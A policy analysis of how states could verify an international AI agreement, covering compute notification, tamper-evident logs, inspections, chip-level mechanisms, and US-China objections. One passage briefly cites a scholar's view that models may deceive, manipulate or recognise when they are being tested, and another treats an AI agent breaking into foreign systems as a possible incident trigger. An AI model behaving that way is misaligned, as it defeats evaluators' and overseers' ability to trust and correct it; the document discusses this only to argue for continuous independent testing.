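Under the notification model in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, Larkspur would notify State A's government or an international body before a large training run. Its compute provider, the company renting out the 20,000 chips, would confirm the notice before granting access. The board compares this to airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking customers' identities. It considers the system technically feasible and leaves the political problems aside. The brief doesn't specify what the provider must verify. At a minimum, the provider could confirm that a notice exists and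 that its dates and number of chips match Larkspur's order. It could then count chip-hours during the run. Neither check requires access to Larkspur's code. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so an automatic warning at 3.5 million would give the authorities time to ask questions.

For billing and maintenance, providers already collect most of the necessary records, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as usable now. Erben and colleagues point out that the records mainly give an upper limit on the size of a run, because a customer may have used the chips for something else. If a developer splits a run among providers, someone has to add up their records, which requires all the relevant countries to take part.

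The check is much weaker when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same group as the provider, as is common among the largest companies, because the confirmation then comes from the company that made the declaration. Erben and colleagues also note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so even the EU would need help from other governments to use such records fully.

Records from providers could make the relationship between states less equal. If developers in State B rent chips from companies in State A, State A learns about State B's projects and State B learns nothing in return.

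### Logs and repeated calculations

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can alter it without leaving a trace. One common method adds to each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. If Larkspur also sends the latest fingerprint to State B every day, it can't secretly change the record of a training run months later, although it could still have written false entries in the first place.

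Inspectors can therefore repeat some of the work. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposes re-running a fraction of the logged activity on hardware that both sides trust. Larkspur might save its model at 1,000 points during training, with fingerprints of the data used in between. Inspectors would pick some of these segments at random, repeat the calculations and see whether they arrive at nearly the same model. If 5% of the segments are false, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1% are false, the chance drops to 45%. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might construct false records that pass this check, so inspectors would need further tests.

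The logs can also be used for compute accounting, which helps rule out secret runs at a known site. In a 90-day quarter, Larkspur's 20,000 chips provide 1.8 million chip-days. Suppose its verified logs account for 1.2 million in training and 500,000 in serving customers. The remaining 100,000 chip-days could produce about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little for a secret run above the European threshold. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same percentage gap would allow 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to exceed it. Small percentage errors matter most at the largest data centres, where the leading developers work.

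Companies can already keep ordinary tamper-evident logs, and the UN board would start with these and self-reporting while better hardware is developed. Ansari considers cryptographic proof of an entire training run still at the research stage. Even a log that contains only fingerprints reveals when and how often a developer trains. To repeat the work, inspectors also need the actual data, code and model, so somebody has to provide a computer that can process these secrets without leaking them.

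### Staff and informants

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would report it. With 20 employees, the chance would be 18%. A government planning to cheat would pick those 20 carefully, making a report even less likely. The government may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

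Whistleblower programmes could offer rewards, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings with inspectors. Employees would need to see parts of their employer's declaration to spot false statements in it. Interviews could catch people who don't intend to reveal anything but give inconsistent answers. Both methods have long been used elsewhere and need no new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work in a country where speaking to foreign inspectors could ruin an employee's life.

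Employees also know things unrelated to compliance, such as unreleased products and methods for training efficiently. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to agreed questions. Even then, a security service may reasonably fear that a foreign official who meets the country's engineers in private will try to recruit them.

National intelligence agencies don't need the other side's consent to check declarations. Most smaller states lack comparable agencies, but Baker and colleagues suggest they could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. That would work as long as the two countries had no shared interest in ignoring a violation.

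### Site inspections

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check a building's design for rooms that could hold undeclared equipment. Scher and Thiergart say states could start such inspections immediately, and Ansari also rates them as ready for use. Inspections are the strongest check available at short notice on whether declared chips are where their owner says they are.

Inspecting a chip doesn't show what it computed last month. Inspections are also labour-intensive, can't monitor a site continuously, and don't help with a site that nobody has found. They do deter tampering with other equipment. A seal on a sensor, for example, is much more useful if an inspector may come to check it at short notice.

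A visit also reveals more than the other checks so far. Inspectors may see how a developer connects and cools its chips, or notice that part of the building is used for military work, and they will remember what they saw. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that code has an advantage here, because both sides can examine it in advance and make sure it keeps only the agreed result. Managed access, which nuclear inspectors have long used, reduces the problem by letting the host accompany inspectors and cover sensitive equipment, but anything covered could also be evidence.

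### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into AI chips, or a device attached to them, that records, proves or limits how they are used. The UN board's brief describes three generations:

- Confidential computing, the feature that keeps data hidden inside a processor, exists now but probably wouldn't withstand every attack by a state.
- Retrofitted devices could report chips' power use and communications, and reveal any tampering, but not what the chips were calculating.
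- Future chips could prove almost any property of a calculation, or enforce a rule about it, without revealing the rest.

The experts the board consulted disagreed widely about how feasible such checks between states are. The most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic said it was totally impossible.

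Caution about features inside the chip seems justified. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for confidential computing and related security functions. Designers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that features inside the chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. If work started this year, they would be widely deployed between late 2031 and 2034.

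Separate devices could be ready sooner, because states can attach them to existing chips and design them for security alone. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the design is still an outline. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electrical approach and cites recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips that include training hidden among declared work for customers, the kind of deception such sensors would have to detect.

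A simpler device would restrict communication between chips instead of analyzing it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. However, developers are learning to train with less communication, which weakens this check. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

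Any monitoring device could contain a hidden means of spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, openly published design, watch its manufacture and take random samples apart. Ansari argues for equipment that reliably shows tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because tamper-proof equipment is unrealistic. That standard is sensible if inspectors can visit and the agreement treats a broken seal as serious.

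States may object even more to hardware that can switch chips off. Baker and colleagues describe a less threatening form of licensing, in which chips would need regular permission from a small set of the inspected state's own computers to keep working. Foreign inspectors would see each permission, which would reveal how many chips the state was running, but they could not refuse it.

### A data centre that both sides secure

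The UN board also suggests neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. In Harack's version, Larkspur trains its model in its own data centre, where special hardware makes fingerprints of the data, code and results. Larkspur later takes the originals to the neutral site. Computers there check them against the fingerprints, repeat parts of the training and run State B's secret tests, and only the agreed result leaves the building.

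Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals could trust such a site. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the building's communications and searches people as they leave, so it can prevent theft. The site can work even if neither side trusts the other's equipment, although both have to trust the hardware that made the fingerprints.

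This arrangement could provide strong evidence about declared runs while revealing very little else. It would not detect a secret data centre, and it would put several countries' most valuable models in one building, where one theft could be disastrous. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think a scheme with a shared data centre and special monitoring hardware is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order", and there is no public sign that rival states have started to build it.

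### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict between assurance and secrecy to explain why arms control is so rare. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes their warning that "transparency might also reveal vulnerabilities" which the other side could exploit in an arms race or war. State A needs a minimum amount of information before it will believe State B. There is also a maximum that State B can reveal before it feels less safe with the agreement than without it. If State A's minimum is higher than State B's maximum, they can't agree on verification, even if both would prefer everyone to comply.

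AI data centres make the problem worse because one cluster may serve a chatbot, train a new model and analyse military intelligence. These uses are hard to tell apart without going inside, and an inspector who goes inside to look for one may learn about the others.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that more effective monitoring technology can sometimes undermine cooperation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), published by the defence site War on the Rocks, applies the point to AI. The analysis that helps State A detect a forbidden training run also helps it draw conclusions from harmless compliance data. State A could combine chip reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when State B's next model will be ready. It could also store the data and analyse it again in five years with a much better AI system.

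Daley describes a cycle in which State B, fearing this, provides less data. State A then becomes less certain that State B is complying, and the agreement's opponents within State A demand more access, which confirms State B's fear. He presents no measurements, so the strength of the effect is unclear. The cycle also isn't inevitable, since technology that provides the same assurance with less data would counteract it. But his argument undermines the assumption that a more powerful sensor always makes an agreement easier to reach.

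### Separating compliance from everything else

Daley calls his remedy "filterability". Monitoring should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't have seen aren't enough. He would have technical experts test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data, and would limit how long anyone may keep the records.

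Even a very narrow answer can reveal something. Suppose the system tells State B once a week whether Larkspur has a large training run under way. Those 52 yes-or-no answers a year contain far too little information to reconstruct a model. But if the answer changes to yes in March and back to no in May, State B can guess that a new model will appear in the summer. Quarterly reports would hide the timing better, but Larkspur could start and finish a 60-day run between two of them. Earlier warning therefore requires giving up some secrecy, however good the cryptography is.

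No pilot has yet shown that this separation works between rival states at the scale of a frontier data centre. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he calls success against a state "conjecture". According to Harack, Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran code on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other, and all three could inspect the code. He thinks developers and regulators could use the method widely now for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on current confidential computing to protect state secrets from the United States or China. The three participants were cooperating, and the demonstration didn't test whether anyone could find an undeclared training run.

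*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two more demanding projects that are under way. Amodo's own pilot combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of H200 chips. At a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment on H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo gives no results for either project. Lucid's is closer to what governments need because it has a team attacking the equipment, but a full trial would also have that team try to steal unrelated secrets through it.

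## China's objections to verification and what they are aimed at

Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars object to much of American AI policy, but rarely to verification. They complain mostly that the US bans chip exports, that Americans write the safety standards, and that China is excluded from the groups that apply them. The main exception is a 2025 dispute over features that could locate or disable Nvidia's chips, in which a Chinese regulator treated a verification technology as a threat.

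These sources carry different weight. A ministry's statement commits the government, at least loosely. The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, is often harsher than the Foreign Ministry, and its articles don't commit the government to anything. A professor at a well-connected university can suggest ideas that officials haven't adopted and may never adopt.

### The reaction to Amodei's essay

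On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan for China called for Washington to stop selling the country powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, act against smuggling, and restrict the remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation and better protection against theft of model weights.

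The two halves of the essay depend on each other because a slowdown could cost the United States its lead, and tighter controls would let American companies slow down without losing it. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger for the US and the world", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On Sunday he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too. Trump brushed aside calls for a slowdown the same day, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Laurie Chen of Reuters reported.

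The Foreign Ministry's reply on Monday was mild. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said everyone should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times article (Qi, 2026), reports the reply without mentioning chips, distillation or inspections. Stan attributes a sharper remark to the Commerce Ministry, that the essay was further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Neither Chen nor Qi mentions such a statement, so the attribution may be wrong.

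The state press was much blunter. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of wanting to choke off China first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional slowdown. It singled out the ban on chips and chipmaking equipment, the crackdown on distillation, and the tighter security against theft of model weights. The complaint about weights is the weakest, since a company that guards its own files takes nothing from China, and any inspection regime would need the same protection. The newspaper also alleged that the broader aim was to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and shut it out of global AI governance.

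The Global Times also quoted researchers, presumably chosen because they agreed with it. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that companies struggling to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy, blamed an American habit of expecting other countries to act as the United States would in their place, but also called for coordination among the major economies.

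Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan cites, made the best point: Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet he wants to hold China back now. A bigger lead might give Washington more to bargain with, but it would also make a joint slowdown a worse deal for China, which would be agreeing to stay further behind.

None of these people objected to reporting or verification as such. Neither the Global Times commentary nor the remarks that Qi collected mention declarations, safety tests or inspectors. That is only weak evidence of China's position, because Amodei had given his critics bigger things to object to and nobody had formally asked Beijing to admit inspectors. The complaint about regulatory monopolies could easily extend to verification if the United States and its allies ran the regime by themselves, but it would be hard to make if China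 had an equal part.

### Dong Ting's case against American safety standards

A month before Amodei's essay, the Chinese scholar Dong Ting made a more careful argument that does address verification. Dong is an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) uses the example of Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected institutions.

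She writes that whoever classifies such a model as potentially catastrophic relies mainly on standards that American institutions designed for American companies' products. When someone then certifies the model as safe to release, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer alone assessed it. Some institutions get full access, others limited access or none, and she thinks this division follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. She concludes that terms such as "safety case", "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" now double as industrial policy, shielding certain companies, controlling who may enter a market and giving export controls "a respectable name".

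Dong calls the pursuit of AI safety legitimate and accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks. But she objects that when the same words both describe a real risk and justify shutting out a competitor, an outsider can't tell which purpose they serve.

The evidence supports some of Dong's claims better than others. She is mostly right about standards, although European law sets its own, and the AI Security Institute, whose tests she describes at the start of her article, is British. China doesn't belong to the international network of government testing bodies. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* goes further, arguing that China's AI industry takes even its definition of "frontier" from Silicon Valley.

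Dong's claim about access is harder to assess. Another ChinaFile contributor reports that Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos and didn't get it. But the EU's cybersecurity agency also had to wait until around June, so being aligned with the United States didn't guarantee early access. Anthropic also had an ordinary safety reason to keep a model that can hack away from foreign security services, whatever their records. On industrial policy, Dong names no export control based on a safety case or a frontier threshold. Amodei gave a better example than any of hers by including a safety slowdown and a chip ban in the same essay.

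Her remedy is more verification. The usual advice is to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, and she thinks this gets the order wrong, because Cold War arms control used satellites, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections precisely when neither side trusted the other. She proposes that:

- evaluators test a model before release for its ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, deceive and manipulate;
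- third parties run tests that others can repeat;
- tamper-evident records show which model ran after release, which tools it used and what it did;
- cryptography lets outsiders confirm those facts without seeing the weights or the data.

She thinks a one-off certificate is worthless because models change quickly and may recognise a test, so checks must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere would decide together what to test and what evidence to require. She admits they would still argue over where to draw red lines and where the test data came from.

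This is an opening for negotiators, but Dong is a scholar, and her article doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. Her proposals cover tests and the use of models but not training compute. She doesn't say whether foreign inspectors should count chips in Chinese data centres, which the Chinese military would probably like much less than a jointly written test.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

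The H20 is a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. Washington stopped sales of the chip in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. Between those dates, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location before export. The bill was meant to catch smuggling, but the technology is much the same as the location checks that researchers propose for verifying an AI agreement.

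On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' demand for tracking. It also said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, then told Nvidia in a commentary to provide convincing proof that its chips were secure.

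Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post arguing that nobody should build such features, because a hidden switch beyond the owner's control is a permanent flaw that hackers would try to find. He was responding to Washington as much as to Beijing. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software, which customers could choose to install, that could estimate where its chips were. This is very different from a hidden shutdown switch, but it would do little to reassure a suspicious regulator.

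The regulator treated a proposal in Congress as if it might describe a chip already on sale, and nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contained either feature. Its suspicion wasn't absurd, though. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought might be diverted to China. Beijing also had a commercial motive. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20, which helped Chinese chipmakers. The public record doesn't show how much of the alarm was commercial rather than about security.

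Either motive would cause trouble for a verification regime that relies on features inside the chip. A company can't prove with a press statement that its chip has no hidden functions, and a buyer has no practical way to examine every circuit in an advanced processor. Such a feature looks like foreign control to Beijing because, under the American bill, it largely would have been. The United States would have written the rule, an American company would have designed the chip, and American officials would have acted on the result.

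Such checks would also cover less and less of China's computing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, while China builds its own hardware (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks China is many years behind in chips. Even so, a regime that could check only American chips would miss the Chinese computing that its American members most wanted to see. To cover it, the regime would need Chinese chipmakers to take part, which gives Beijing some influence over the design.

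### What China proposes instead

Parts of the Chinese government's own programme for governing AI are close to what supporters of verification want. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, "technological monitoring", early warning and emergency response systems, all within a global framework based on consensus. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and earlier statements. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN asked for stronger evaluation of AI throughout its life cycle, and the Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

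The 2023 initiative also sets out China's official objections. It says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", by which Beijing chiefly means American chip controls. The same document, issued nearly three years before Amodei's essay, supports testing and assessing AI systems according to their level of risk.

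MIRI wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development and was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection is not a balanced sample. None of the statements commits China to declaring its training compute or letting in foreign inspectors. Xi's "technological monitoring" could mean monitoring by an international body, or just as easily each government monitoring its own companies, which Chinese regulators already have wide powers to do. Some Chinese researchers have gone further than their government by helping Western colleagues write a proposal on how the two countries could verify each other's claims.

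Beijing consistently wants the UN at the centre. Asked on 28 September whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for the world, Guo said China wants to uphold the UN's role as "the main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang's proposal is directly relevant to Dong's first complaint because it would give China a role in writing the standards.

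China's preference for the UN is partly self-interested. China has good relations with many developing countries, each of which has a vote in the General Assembly. If inspectors referred breaches to the Security Council, as they do in nuclear matters, China could veto any punishment. The United States could do the same, so the veto would weaken enforcement against both countries equally, but it would not protect countries that lack one.

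### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September. On 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi met at the White House a few days later and agreed on a standing dialogue and an incident channel. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

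*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry describes the New York talks as the first AI dialogue and says they took place under US-China trade consultations. If the officials who discuss AI incidents also negotiate tariffs and market access, either side can easily make progress on safety depend on a trade concession. But the arrangement also gives the talks senior leaders with authority to make deals, which the 2024 dialogue in Geneva lacked.

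Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told the Straits Times that an incident channel doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, because it is based on shared vulnerabilities. Agreed contacts and a common way of classifying incidents could help them establish facts and intentions before a crisis grows. Earlier hotlines have a poor record. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

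The channel would need reporting rules and staff that the two countries haven't yet put in place. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and then find technical staff to run the channel. He expects a typical trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would require serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a system without doing damage might therefore count under Triolo's test but not under Chan's.

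EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November, public statements still hadn't covered who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two countries' armed forces are better organised. They held a two-day meeting in Washington on crisis communications in early November and another in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air.

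Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military decision that involves AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays from Xinhua, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

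The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that it took place or produced anything. It may have happened quietly, or the two sides may have postponed it until Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year, which they expect to hold within days.

The planned agenda was modest in any case. Bessent had spoken of exchanging best practices for testing models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the law scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would serve verification better, because an outsider can check whether a company has met a requirement but not whether it has absorbed a best practice.

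### The American replies

American officials answer Chinese complaints about containment partly by accusing Chinese companies of copying. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. The Treasury has since sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, a move that China's Commerce Ministry says had no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

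Even if the accusation is entirely true, it doesn't refute Dong's objection, because copying by Chinese companies wouldn't make standards written only by Americans any fairer. It would only give American companies a reason to guard their models. The accusation does make inspections harder to arrange, since American companies will be slow to open their laboratories to people from a country they accuse of taking their work.

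A second reply is that China wouldn't keep its word. A ChinaFile contributor reports critics' view that Beijing has long dissembled, on matters from military communications to arms control, and would use talks mainly to complain about export controls. The criticism has some support, since diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation at the Geneva talks in 2024. The contributor also points out that the two countries agreed later that year to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Doubts about China's honesty are a reason for verification, and they count against an agreement only if the available checks are too weak to catch cheating.

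Dong herself gives the most persuasive American reply, writing that Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge without external verification, however sincere it may be. That objection applies to most of China's official statements on AI safety and to the November understanding on military AI. Bessent presented that understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, but nobody has written it down or proposed a way to check it.

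American officials don't deny that they want to stay ahead. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States is "not pursuing the strangulation of China" but insists on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Bessent said in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese commentators who describe the goal as keeping China behind are therefore largely repeating American policy, though they leave out the security reasons American officials give.

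### Which objections a different design could meet

| Objection | Who makes it | What a change of design could do |
|---|---|---|
| American institutions write the standards | Dong | Most of what is needed: joint authorship, and tests that either side can repeat |
| Chips could contain hidden tracking or a shutdown switch | China's internet regulator | A lot: separate devices that both sides inspect and that can't switch anything off |
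| The United States shuts China out of AI governance | The Global Times | A lot: equal membership and an equal vote on changes to the rules |
| Access to models follows political camps | Dong | Something: published criteria for access, though no country will hand a rival its best hacking tools |
| Safety terms disguise export controls | Dong | Something: a ban on using declarations to enforce those controls |
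| Chip bans and limits on remote computing hold China back | The Commerce Ministry and the Global Times | Nothing, unless Washington changes the policy |
| The United States wants to widen its lead before it negotiates | The Global Times and Xiang | Nothing |

The hardest cases are those where an honest declaration would help the other side enforce its export controls. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said on 1 December that such rules are meant to suppress Chinese AI and that they interfere with China's cooperation with other countries.

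Suppose a Chinese developer rents 8,000 advanced chips in a third country. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a training run would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 36 days, and the developer would have to declare it. A full declaration would name the data centre, and the company renting out the chips would confirm it. American officials who read the declaration could press that company to end the contract. If the company did so, the developer would lose its chips because it had reported honestly, and other Chinese developers would learn not to do the same.

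An international body could keep the location secret and pass on only the total. The parties could also promise not to use declarations against each other's companies. But the promise would require American officials to ignore evidence of what they consider a violation, and China could not confirm that they had ignored it. Making the declared and inspected use of those chips legal under American rules would be more reliable, because declaring them would not reveal a violation. That would require a change in export policy, which the people who design sensors and declaration forms cannot make.

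A government that wants to avoid inspection can also raise objections that a better design would meet. Offering that design would show whether the objections are sincere. If Washington proposed a joint test on the terms Dong describes, with shared authorship, repeatable results and no American hardware that China couldn't examine, Beijing would have to accept it or give a different reason for refusing. Neither government appears to have made such an offer in public.

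## Objections from the United States and from states without leading developers

The United States government objects to international oversight of AI mainly because it doesn't want foreigners making rules for Americans. Many smaller and poorer countries already live with foreign rules and AI models, and they tend to want more oversight, provided they have some part in it.

### The American case against global governance

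The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set out the American position at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that AI policy has to be local to serve the needs of particular people, and that international schemes are either symbolic or take away countries' self-determination. He also argued that a focus on safety protects established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He cited the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states due to meet in Geneva that July, as an example of a body that maintains "a general atmosphere of fear."

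Kratsios made his claim about developing countries in a speech that also promoted American technology. He announced financing and volunteer engineers to help countries adopt American chips, data centres and models, which he presented as a route to "AI sovereignty". He may still be right about the danger, but he gave no example of a safety rule that had shut a poor country out.

The United States nevertheless endorsed the summit's declaration, along with 89 other countries, the European Union and a UN agency. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains no duty to report compute or test results, which makes the endorsement less surprising. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and mentions "industry-led voluntary measures" for security. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the signature as a possible sign that Washington is open to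 voluntary cooperation. That seems fair, though China, Russia and Iran also endorsed the declaration, which suggests that it required little of its signatories.

Kratsios was firmer at the UN Security Council on 23 September. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He added that Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf and that other countries should do the same for their own people. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he wanted bodies like the Council to share best practices and help countries build their own capacity.

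Kratsios told other governments to regulate their own markets, which fits poorly with Vice President Vance's complaints about European regulation. The EU does this when it asks an American company for the training compute of a model the company sells in Europe. Kratsios's principle rules out a UN agency that writes binding rules, but it doesn't clearly rule out a treaty under which the United States and another country check each other's declarations while each keeps its own laws.

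The leading American companies don't all share their government's view. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that, at the same Council meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree on common testing standards and work out how to verify what models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for international safeguards.

### A lost lead and lost secrets

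Trump's second objection would apply even to a treaty between two equal parties. In late September he said he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on regulating AI, because cooperating would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. Babel's *Трамп заявив, що не хоче співпрацювати з Китаєм у регулюванні ШІ*, a Ukrainian article based on Reuters, adds that he wants the United States to stay ahead.

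Trump's tone softened after the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, as long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* quotes his claim that China has none. The claim is wrong because China requires security assessments, though these mostly concern content.

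On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. News organisations disagree about what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he opposed any form of "globalist regulation", while Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* has "robust regulation". If he said "globalist", he was objecting to foreign rules and could still accept strict American ones. "Robust" would mean that he objected to strict rules of any kind, so his guardrails would have to be weak. "Globalist" is closer to what he and Kratsios had told the UN in September, so he may have used that word, but this is only a guess.

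The argument about the lead is that AI will determine which country is the most powerful, that regulation slows developers down, and that China would ignore the rules. This argument has some force against limits on training or release but is much weaker against reporting, because a company that already knows its compute total loses little time by declaring it. Americans could still reasonably worry that their own journalists, courts and whistleblowers would expose American cheating sooner than inspectors would expose Chinese cheating, so a treaty with weak checks would bind only the United States.

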